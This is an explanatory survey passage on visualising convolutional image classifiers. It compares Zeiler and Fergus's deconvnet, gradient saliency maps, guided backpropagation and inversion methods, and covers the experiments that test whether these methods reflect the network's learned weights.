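# Generator-based visualisation of convolutional networks compared with deconvolution, saliency maps and inversion

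## What a convolutional network computes and what one can ask about it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that processes images using patterns learned from examples. Given a photograph, it applies several layers of arithmetic to produce one score for each category in its training data, such as "wombat" or "space shuttle". CNNs became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012. Anyone can print the numbers that a CNN computes between the photograph and the scores, but there are hundreds of thousands of them for each image, and none is labelled with its meaning.

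Visualisation methods turn those numbers into pictures. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, date the first attempts on CNNs to 2013. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made one of them in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted the pictures because, they argued, improving a network without some understanding of how it works comes down to trial and error.

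### From pixels to class scores

The founding studies used AlexNet or networks much like it. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images. A variant won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is long out of date as a classifier. Grün and colleagues put the error rate of its top prediction at 41.8%, against 23.4% for the later ResNet-101.

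An image enters AlexNet as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each an 11 by 11 by 3 block of weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until the filter has covered the whole image. This operation is called convolution. It produces a grid of sums called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The 96 filters produce 96 maps of 55 by 55.

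(The published input size, 224 by 224, does not quite fit. Fifty-five positions at steps of four need 227 pixels, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55, and 227 is the size in the definition file for AlexNet's near-copy CaffeNet that yrevar posted on GitHub.)

Next comes the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which sets every negative value to zero. For one position of one filter the whole computation is

h = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

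where the x's are the inputs under the filter, the w's its weights and b its bias. The single number h is a *unit*, or neuron, and its value for a particular image is its *activation*. Usage varies on this point: Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, apply "neuron" to the filter itself, which stands behind all 3,025 units of a map.

Hadji and Wildes (2018) explain in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* that this sharing of filters keeps the number of weights manageable. The conv1 layer has 290,400 units but only 34,848 weights, 363 for each filter. If every unit had its own weights, the layer would need about 105 million.

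Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small window. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur (2018) show a grid with the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0 and 1 2 3 4, which two by two windows reduce to the rows 6 8 and 3 4. AlexNet uses overlapping three by three windows, spaced two apart, which reduce a 55 by 55 map to 27 by 27. Pooling makes the later layers less sensitive to small shifts of the image, but it also discards the position of the maximum within each window.

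The later convolutional layers apply the same operation to the maps of the layer below instead of the colour values. AlexNet pools after conv1, conv2 and conv5.

| Layer | Filters | Units | Left after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 27 × 27 × 96 = 69,984 |
| conv2 | 256 of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 |
| conv3 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | no pooling |
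| conv4 | 384 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | no pooling |
| conv5 | 256 of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 | |
| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 | |
| fc8 | fully connected | 1,000 | |

The 2012 paper gives 253,440 units for conv1, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) corrected to 290,400 in the reprint. Some filters cover only half of the previous layer's maps (48 of 96 for conv2) because the network ran on two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers.

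In the three fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, every unit takes a weighted sum over the entire layer below. The 1,000 outputs of fc8 are the *class scores*. The softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one, Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where sᵢ is the score of class i. Visualisation usually works with the score rather than the probability because, as Qin and colleagues explain, a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image more typical of the class.

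Many of the experiments used CaffeNet, a copy of AlexNet distributed with Caffe, the deep-learning software of the Berkeley group BAIR. The readme of the model, which bears the name BVLC, lists two differences from AlexNet. CaffeNet was trained without random changes to the lighting of the training images, and it applies pooling before normalisation rather than after it. The normalisation step, which follows conv1 and conv2, scales each activation down when neighbouring maps are active at the same position. For most purposes, results on one network carry over to the other, and researchers often call both "AlexNet".

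### Receptive fields and codes

A unit in conv1 depends on a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. This patch is its *receptive field*, the part of the image that can affect its value. Each later layer combines neighbouring units and so covers more of the image, and pooling speeds up the growth. The filter sizes and steps give receptive fields 51 pixels wide for conv2, 99 for conv3, 131 for conv4 and 163 for conv5. From fc6 upwards, the receptive field is the whole image. A picture made for a conv2 unit can therefore show at most a corner or a bit of texture, while one made for a conv5 unit can fit an animal's head.

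The *code* of an image at a given layer is the full set of that layer's activations for the image. The code depends on exactly where the activations are read. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), conv1 refers to the activations after ReLU, pooling and normalisation, so the code has 69,984 values rather than the 290,400 present before pooling.

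A code does not generally determine its image, because the layers discard information. The ReLU maps both −3 and −7 to zero, and pooling drops most of its input. Any network trained to classify can be expected to lose some information, since the label "wombat" does not depend on the colour of the sky. Two photographs that differ only in ways the layers discard have the same code. Any image that produces a given code or activation is a *pre-image* of it.

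### Derivatives with respect to the pixels

Training adjusts the weights by backpropagation, which calculates, from the last layer back to the first, how much a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. Visualisation uses the same procedure but keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation past conv1 to the pixels. The calculation can start from any unit. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) describes it as a forward pass through the network followed by a backward pass of one neuron's activation.

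The backward pass begins with the number 1 at the chosen unit. At a convolutional or fully connected layer it multiplies by the weights that the forward pass used. At a ReLU it lets the signal through if the unit was active for this image, and otherwise replaces it with zero. At a pooling window it sends everything to the input that held the maximum; in the grid above, whatever arrives at the 6 goes to the cell where the 6 stood. What comes out at the bottom is one number for each colour value of each pixel, the partial derivative of the activation with respect to that value. If g is the array of these derivatives and d a small change to the image x, then

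a(x + d) ≈ a(x) + g · d

The approximation holds only close to x, because the derivatives change once the image changes enough to activate other units or to make a different input the largest in a pooling window.

### Four questions

The four families of methods address four questions, which are easy to run together because every answer comes as a picture.

- **Deconvolution:** what in this image excited the unit?
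- **Saliency:** which pixels of this image is the output sensitive to?
- **Inversion:** what does the code retain of the image?
- **Activation maximisation**, with or without a trained image generator: what does the unit respond to in general?

Deconvolution is used to find the pixels that produced a unit's activation, and saliency maps show where a small change would alter it most. These pixels can differ. For example, if a unit computes 2p + 5q from two pixels, with p at 10 and q at 0, its activation of 20 comes entirely from p, yet a small change in q would alter it more than the same change in p.

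The methods differ in how closely their results depend on a given image. Deconvolution and saliency are strongly *image-specific* because their backward pass uses the network's internal state from processing that image. Zeiler and Fergus note that this is why their projections resemble a piece of the input, and they present the nine strongest activations of each feature map to show how varied its triggers are. Inversion also starts from a given image, but the code is the only information about that image used in the reconstruction. Activation maximisation needs no starting image, so it can suggest what a unit is for but cannot explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a tennis ball. Zeiler and Fergus also objected that a single best input reveals nothing about the unit's invariances, meaning the changes to the input that leave its activation the same.

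The methods also differ in that inversion deals with a whole code, while the other three normally deal with a single unit, which may be a class score. This matters because a layer can hold information that none of its units holds alone. For example, the 4,096 units of fc7 can together encode where in the frame a dog is standing even if no single unit does.

Grün and colleagues instead classify the methods by algorithm. They group deconvolution with saliency maps because both send a signal backwards through the network, and inversion with activation maximisation because both produce a new image. Their third class contains methods that alter the input, for instance by sliding a grey square across a photograph, and observe the effect on the output.

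### Why a synthesised image needs a prior

Deconvolution and saliency maps start from a real photograph and make one backward pass through the network. Inversion and generator-based visualisation have to produce a new image, which introduces a separate difficulty.

In its basic form, activation maximisation starts from random pixels and repeats the step x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size. Each step moves the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Nothing in the procedure favours recognisable images. CaffeNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values and an activation is one number, so a great many different inputs produce any given activation within the unit's range. Inversion has more constraints, but still too few to determine the image. The class scores put 1,000 conditions on those 154,587 values, and even the pooled code of conv1 supplies fewer conditions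 than there are unknowns. Photographs make up a tiny share of all possible pixel grids. Training fixes the network's behaviour only on photographs, and following the derivative can lead away from them. Qin and colleagues report that, for units in the higher layers, the resulting patterns tend to be unrealistic and impossible to interpret.

The remedy is a *natural image prior*, which is anything that pushes the search towards images resembling photographs. In the simplest version, the search maximises a(x) − R(x), where R is a hand-written penalty that grows as x looks less natural and may target extreme pixel values or fine-grained noise. Inversion by optimisation similarly minimises the distance between the code of x and the target code, plus R(x). Alternatively, a network can learn the prior from photographs, as the inversion networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox do.

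A prior also makes the picture harder to interpret, because some of what appears in it comes from the prior rather than the network under study. A strong learned prior adds a lot. When Dosovitskiy and Brox applied their method to older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures, the reconstructions often had grass and sky in the right colours, even though the descriptors contained no colour information. The colours were occasionally wrong. A weak prior adds less, but people may not be able to recognise the resulting images. Every method that synthesises images has to balance these two problems.

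### Three meanings of "deconvolution"

The word "deconvolution" causes more confusion in this literature than any other, since it names three separate things.

The oldest is a model that learns from unlabelled images. In *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011) built a hierarchy that breaks images down into edges, junctions, object parts and whole objects. It alternates max pooling with sparse coding, which describes an image with as few active features as possible. The name comes from *Deconvolutional Networks*, an earlier paper in which Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues called their method "totally unsupervised".

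In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus repurposed deconvolutional networks to visualise CNNs. Their deconvnet is not trained itself, but attaches to a trained CNN and projects one activation back to the pixels through that CNN's own filters. Discussions of visualisation use "deconvnet" in this sense.

The third meaning comes from image generators, networks that turn a vector or a code into a picture. These networks have to enlarge small maps, and many authors call the layers that do so "deconvolutional". Dosovitskiy and Brox prefer *up-convolutional*, which is clearer. Their version replaces each value of a map with a two-by-two block that has the value in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and then applies a convolution to the enlarged map. The generator learns the filters in these layers during its own training. Dosovitskiy and Brox warn against confusing their method with the deconvnet, which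 also uses the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers, whereas their networks receive only the code.

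## Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet: projecting one activation back to the image

Zeiler and Fergus described the deconvnet, their procedure for projecting one activation back to the pixels, in November 2013 and published a revised version at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2014. They had already tried it in January 2013, in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The backward pass recovered many of the input image's edges with max pooling, but no discernible structure with average pooling, which passes on the mean of each window. The deconvnet relies on the location of the maximum within each window, and a mean has no such location.

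### The procedure

1. Run the photograph forward through the network. At every pooling window, record which input held the maximum. These records are the *switches*.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. *Unpool*: put each value back at the position that its switch gives, and fill the rest of the window with zeros. Layers without pooling skip this step.
4. *Rectify*: set negative values to zero.
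5. *Filter*: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which gives a signal for the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

If R is the signal that arrives at a layer from above, the signal for the layer below is

R′ = Fᵀ max(0, U R)

where U stands for unpooling with the recorded switches and Fᵀ for the transposed filters. In the forward pass, a filter turns a patch of the map beneath it into one number. In the backward pass, that number lays a copy of the filter, scaled by the number, over the same patch, and overlapping copies add up. Software can do this by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and running an ordinary convolution. The step only approximately inverts the forward pass, because a sum does not determine the terms that went into it.

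Zeiler and Fergus rectify because the forward maps have no negative values after the ReLU, so a valid reconstruction should have none either. They also tried blocking the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, as ordinary backpropagation does, and found the pictures much less clear. The deconvnet leaves out the normalisation layers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, showed that the procedure otherwise amounts to computing a derivative by backpropagation.

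### One pooling window in numbers

In a two-by-two window with the rows 1 1 and 5 6, max pooling passes on the 6, and the switch records "bottom right". If the backward pass later brings 2.5 to this window from the layers above, unpooling produces the rows 0 0 and 0 2.5.

Without the switch, the procedure would need a fixed rule. It could spread the signal evenly, with 0.625 in each cell, or always use the same cell and misplace the signal whenever the maximum was in another one.

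The switch restores only the position of the maximum. The 5 is lost, although it was nearly as large as the 6, and a window with the rows 0 0 and 0 6 would have given the same result. The 6 is also lost, unless the projection starts at that value. The 2.5 depends on the strength of the chosen activation and on the weights between that activation and the window.

Zeiler and colleagues measured the effect of switches in 2011, in the unsupervised model from which the deconvnet takes its name. They rebuilt images from the 25 strongest activations of a layer and changed how the unpooling placed each value. Spreading the value over its window blurred the images, and placing it at the window's centre shifted parts of the images. A classifier using the rebuilt images also became less accurate.

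### The nine strongest activations

For the main display, Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 of a trained network. They searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs for the nine strongest activations of each map and projected each activation separately. They printed every projection beside the patch of the photograph it came from.

In layer 2, the projections showed corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 showed text and textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with one map for dogs' faces and another for birds' legs. Layer 5 showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a variety of poses. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the features build on one another and become more invariant from layer to layer.

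Part of this progression follows from the architecture, since the receptive fields in their network grow from 27 pixels wide in layer 2 to 139 in layer 5. But the nine pictures for one map resemble each other, and a layer 4 map responds to birds' legs, because of training rather than the architecture.

One layer 5 map is the best example of why it helps to project activations instead of just looking at the patches. Its nine patches appear to have little in common because the objects in the foreground differ. The projections leave out the objects and show the grass behind them, which someone looking only at the patches could easily miss.

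Zeiler and Fergus still relied on looking at pictures to interpret the grass map, and they did not publish a test in which they covered the grass. Hadji and Wildes consider such subjective interpretation a major limitation of visualisation in general, because the people who judge the pictures are usually the ones who devised the method.

Zeiler and Fergus also projected the strongest activation of selected feature maps at eight points during training, from epoch 1 to epoch 64. The projections for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50. Occasionally a projection changed abruptly because a different image had begun to produce the map's strongest activation.

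### The redesign of AlexNet

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus find two faults in the first two layers of AlexNet. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. They attributed these artefacts to the first layer's step of four pixels.

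They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two. The smaller step quadrupled the number of first-layer units, from 290,400 to 1,161,600. The new second-layer pictures no longer had the artefacts, and the classification error fell.

| Network | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation | Top-5 error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% | not given |
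| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% | not given |
| Five AlexNets combined | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five redesigned networks combined | 36.7% | 15.3% | 15.3% |

For a single network, the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the five best guesses) fell by 1.6 percentage points. Zeiler and Fergus give 1.7 because they compare with the 18.2% that AlexNet's developers reported. They call this a test result, but both error rates are for the validation set. Clarifai, Zeiler's entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest, soon surpassed this result, winning with a test error of 11.7%.

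It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pictures. The redesigned network also has a step of two in its second layer and drops AlexNet's division of layers 3 to 5 between two graphics cards. No published run changes only the first-layer filters or only their step. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the error by another half point, to 16.0%, by adding more filters to layers 3 to 5, a change they do not trace to any picture. Part of the diagnosis did not need a deconvnet, because first-layer filters act directly on pixels and can be printed as small images. The deconvnet's contribution was to expose the aliasing in the second layer.

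### Covering the image with a grey square

A projection can look convincing and still be wrong about what activated the unit, so Zeiler and Fergus checked theirs with a method that uses no backward pass. They slid a grey square over a photograph and ran the network for each position. Each time they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of the layer 5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If a projection shows what caused an activation, covering that part of the photograph should reduce the map's total activation.

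In one of Zeiler and Fergus's three published examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

In one of the other two photographs, a picture of a car labelled "car wheel", the strongest map responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In the other, a picture of an Afghan hound, the strongest map responded to faces, but the probability depended on the dog. The class score draws on many maps, and the strongest does not necessarily affect it most, so projecting the strongest activation is not a reliable way to explain a classification.

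Zeiler and Fergus also took the drops in activity as validation of their other visualisations, but three photographs without summary figures are weak evidence for that. Covering parts of a photograph with a grey square can confirm that the projection lies in the right region, but the plain patch of photograph would pass the same test. It cannot confirm the details within the projection, such as the emphasis on a dog's eyes and nose.

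The square itself can disturb the network. Grün and colleagues found that its colour affects which regions appear important. They also point out that CNNs are very sensitive to edges, so a plain square may add a feature as well as remove one. Later researchers filled the square with random pixel values to reduce this risk.

### Dependence on the photograph

The switches make a deconvnet projection image-specific. In the 2011 model, projections from the same layer 4 feature map looked quite different depending on which input had set the switches. A projection therefore gets its strokes and textures from the network's filters and much of their arrangement from the switches.

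It is hard to tell how much of the picture depends on the chosen unit. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the switches fixed and selected a different neuron, and the result barely changed, particularly in deep layers. They also observed that finding a photograph that strongly activates a neuron already characterises the neuron before any projection. Much of what viewers learn about a map from the top-nine displays may therefore come from the choice of photographs.

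Zeiler and Fergus warn that their projections "are not samples from the model, since there is no generative process involved". Sampling from a model means drawing new images from a probability distribution it has learned. A classifier like AlexNet learns the probabilities of labels given an image, not a distribution over images, and the deconvnet does not add that distribution. The deconvnet can only bring out structure in an existing photograph. The resulting projection is also not guaranteed to activate the unit if it is fed back into the network.

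Zeiler and Fergus name another shortcoming, which is that the method shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer.

### Nine examples as evidence of invariance

Earlier researchers had tried to describe a unit's invariances with a formula. They found the input that activated the unit most and used second derivatives to measure how quickly the activation fell off around it. Zeiler and Fergus thought this too simple for the higher layers, where invariances are complex. They offered the nine projections as a "non-parametric" view of invariance, which shows a range of real cases without fitting a formula to them.

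Such a display does show that the map responds strongly to all nine patches despite their differences. If the patches contain dogs in nine poses, the map tolerates those changes of pose.

The display of a map's nine strongest activations is much weaker evidence about how the map responds to everything else. A layer 5 map has 169 positions, so 50,000 photographs produce about 8.5 million activations, and the display contains roughly one in a million of them. It leaves out activations just below the top nine, so a map whose nine best patches are all dogs might respond almost as strongly to foxes without the display showing it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If one of these produces the highest activations, it can take all nine places. The photographs may also not include an image that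 would reveal what else the map responds to, an objection that the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) raises against any search through a dataset.

Invariance can be tested directly by applying a known change to an image and measuring the network's response. The first version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper included two such tests, which the published version omits. In one, they shifted, scaled and rotated five photographs and measured how much the network's features changed. Small changes to the photographs had a large effect on layer 1 and a much smaller one on layer 7. The network's output was stable under shifting and scaling but generally not under rotation.

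In the other test, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five frontal photographs of dogs and checked whether the code changed in the same way each time. A lower score means the changes agree more. In layer 5, the score was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed covers. In layer 7, the difference nearly disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). Both experiments are small and concern whole codes, so they do not show which image changes any single map tolerates.

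A month after the deconvnet paper, Fergus co-authored a paper that weakens the case for interpreting units individually. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most excite one unit with those that give the highest value for a random weighted mixture of all the units in a layer. In both a CNN trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, the images for the random mixtures had as much in common as those for the single units. A coherent set of top images therefore does not prove that a unit has a special role in the network. The comparison is limited because the researchers judged a few rows of images by eye, and they looked at whole images without projecting activations back to them.

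Later work also looks beyond single units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) treats each unit as one possible direction in the space of a layer's activations. It uses methods such as sparse coding to find other directions, then scores how interpretable each one is with an automated measure based on human judgement.

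## Saliency maps and guided backpropagation, and the tests of whether they depend on the network

Zeiler and Fergus searched for photographs that excite a given feature map, whereas Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman started from a photograph and a class. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they ranked the photograph's pixels by their influence on the class score and displayed the ranking as a *saliency map*. The map is produced by one backward pass, which can start from any unit, including those in the fully connected layers.

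### The derivative of a class score

If a class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels,

S(x) = w · x + b

the weights would rank the pixels directly. The class score of a CNN is not a weighted sum, but close to a given photograph x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), where w = ∂S/∂x at x₀

The terms that do not depend on x form the constant b, which gives the same form as before. Backpropagation supplies w.

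The derivative has three values for each pixel, one per colour channel. The saliency map keeps the largest of them and ignores its sign:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4, the pixel gets the value 0.9. Viewers can see that a small change to this pixel would affect the score, but not that more green would lower it. Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten such maps from cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, because their network also classified an image by averaging over ten copies. They used the same derivative to synthesise pictures of whole classes.

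Since a derivative describes only small changes, a saliency map can miss pixels that strongly affect the score. Suppose a score rises with one pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat. If the pixel's value is 2, the derivative is zero and the map is black there, although setting the pixel to zero would remove the whole score.

### Locating objects without box labels

Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC-2013), which required drawing a box around the object. They had trained their network only on class labels.

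To locate an object, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as probable object and the 30% with the lowest as probable background, and built a colour model of each. GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, used these models to divide the whole image into object and background. The colour models were needed because a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. The bounding box enclosed the largest connected piece of object. The paper repeated the procedure for each of the network's five most probable classes.

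The top-5 error on the test set was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the contest's winner, which was trained on bounding boxes. The team's 2012 entry, an older type of model that was also fully supervised, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

This is a good result for a network that was never trained on boxes, but it is only indirect evidence about the maps. The boxes also depended partly on the colour segmentation, and there is no published figure for the maps without it. ImageNet photographs tend to have one prominent object, so a map that marked whatever was in the foreground would do well for any class. Mahendran and Vedaldi later came close to the best segmentation results on ImageNet with maps of this kind. Selecting a different class unit did not make their maps pick out a different object, so accurate boxes are possible without a class-specific map.

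### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet and the gradient differ only at ReLU layers. At a convolutional layer, both convolve the returning signal with the flipped filter. At a max pooling layer, both send it to the input that held the maximum. At a ReLU, the gradient lets the signal through if the unit was active in the forward pass, while the deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active.

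In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg and colleagues added a third rule, *guided backpropagation*, which requires both conditions. The table shows the three rules applied to four units, where z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass and R is the signal returning from the layers above.

| Method | Signal passes where | z = 3, R = 2 | z = −2, R = 5 | z = 4, R = −1 | z = −1, R = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
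| Gradient (saliency map) | z > 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the deconvnet passes on a signal of 5 through a unit that was inactive for this photograph. In the third, the unit was active and lowered the score, but only the gradient keeps that information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call it a clear drawback of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation that neither can identify a negative influence on the output. A value in w is also a rate of change of the score, whereas these two methods drop some of the signals in the backward pass, so their results are not derivatives of anything in the network.

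The choice of rule has a large effect on the pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi built eight versions of the backward pass by combining four treatments of the ReLU with two treatments of pooling, one that used the switches and one that always placed the value at the centre of its window. Dropping negative returning signals brought out the edges of objects, and without that step the pictures were fuzzy patches. Using the switches made the pictures only slightly clearer. The version that applied both ReLU conditions without switches produced a picture that was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's. The record of which units were active can therefore replace much of the information that the deconvnet gets from its switches.

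### Guided backpropagation for networks without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues replaced each max-pooling layer in their network with a convolution that moves its filter two positions at a time. The ImageNet version had a top-1 error of 41.2%, against 40.7% for AlexNet, with about a sixth of the weights. Without pooling windows, the network had no switches for deconvolution to use, so they needed a new visualisation method.

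Without switches, nothing in the deconvnet's backward pass depends on a photograph, so its output should show what a unit has learned in general. This worked for the first three layers, where each filter produced a recognisable pattern, but the pictures for higher layers had no sharp structure. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to invariance: a unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so there is no single pattern to draw, and a photograph is needed to determine which one to show.

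Guided backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the photograph gave that ReLU a positive input and the returning signal is itself positive. The second condition removes signals from units that lower the activation under study.

To compare the methods, they needed switches, so they replaced the two-position steps in their trained network with max pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they also tried CaffeNet, which had max pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged all the results by eye, on a handful of images. The comparison supports the claim that guided backpropagation makes sharper pictures, but it does not test whether the extra detail reflects anything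 about the unit.

### Where the sharp detail comes from

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the detail comes mostly from the photograph. Their analysis begins with a small network with random weights: one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. If yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter and Vᵢⱼₖ the weight from that filter at that patch to class k, the score is

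Sₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ max(0, wᵢ · yⱼ)

The backward pass from class k places copies of the filters over each patch, each scaled by its V. Guided backpropagation uses a filter only if it was active on the patch (wᵢ · yⱼ > 0) and its V is positive.

The random filters point in all directions equally. Those that are active on a patch y all lie on the same side as y, and when one averages them, their sideways components cancel. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is

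(c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the random weights. It is a scaled copy of the patch. The V's that remain are all positive, so they cannot cancel this average. When the copies return to their places, they reassemble the image. The theorem states the result as

guided backpropagation(x) ≈ x

Because the class k no longer appears, an untrained network produces the same sharp picture of the cat in the photograph whichever class one selects.

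The same calculation gives noise for the gradient and the deconvnet. The gradient uses V's of both signs, which cancel on average. The deconvnet uses only positive V's, but it includes filters that were inactive on the patch, and the average over all the filters is zero. With max pooling, the deconvnet recovers the image too, because the maximum of a window nearly always comes from an active unit, so the switches exclude most of the inactive filters. Some inactive filters remain, which Nie and colleagues suggest as a reason for the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

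The theorem needed a correction after Leon Sixt pointed out an error in its proof. The acknowledgements mention the error but do not describe it. The published proof also relies on an approximation. It divides each recovered patch by its length ‖y‖ and assumes that all patches have the same length. Patches of real photographs differ in brightness, so the calculation strictly gives the photograph with dark areas strengthened relative to bright ones. The main argument still holds because this picture would still be a version of the input that does not depend on the class.

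#### Small filters

The averaging works only with enough filters, and the number needed grows with filter size. For filters of 3 by 3 by 3, or 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a weight for every value in the image (150,528 for a 224 by 224 image), so the layer would need thousands of times as many. They attribute the crisp pictures mainly to the local connections of a CNN together with the rule that drops negative signals.

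Their experiments agree with this. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 by 3, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, but the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. When they added max pooling, the deconvnet also produced a recognisable cat. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a CNN with 64 filters.

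#### Trained networks

A trained network's filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns are left out of the image. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result in a trained network as partial image recovery. In VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN from 2014, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of the photograph when the weights were random, but left out much of the background when they were trained.

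The theoretical argument that trained networks are also insensitive to class is weaker. It relies on two units in the first fully connected layer whose incoming weights have similar histograms. But two units can have identical histograms even if their large weights are on quite different inputs.

The experimental evidence for this is better. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random and measured the distance between the pictures computed for them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures stayed almost the same.

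The gradient maps also differed strongly between classes when VGG-16 had random weights. Such a network has not learned any class, so a map that changes with the class does not necessarily mark pixels relevant to that class.

Mahendran and Vedaldi had found less difference between the methods. When they selected a different unit, the gradient and deconvnet pictures both barely changed, and a random positive mixture of all the units gave much the same result. They compared pictures from AlexNet by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues calculated distances for VGG-16. Both findings may be correct, because two noisy maps can cover the same object and look alike while their pixel values differ.

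Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights in VGG-16's convolutional layers and gave the fully connected layers random weights. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as in the fully trained network. When they also randomised convolutional layers, more of the background appeared. Guided backpropagation's recovery of the input image therefore depends on what the convolutional filters have learned, but does not reflect how the last layers turn those features into a class.

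### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. They destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its maps changed, because a map can help find a fault in a network only if it changes when the network changes.

In the weight test, they replaced the trained weights of the output layer with random values, then those of the next layer down, and so on to the first layer. They recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet network whose weights they randomised in 17 blocks, and smaller networks trained on simple greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST).

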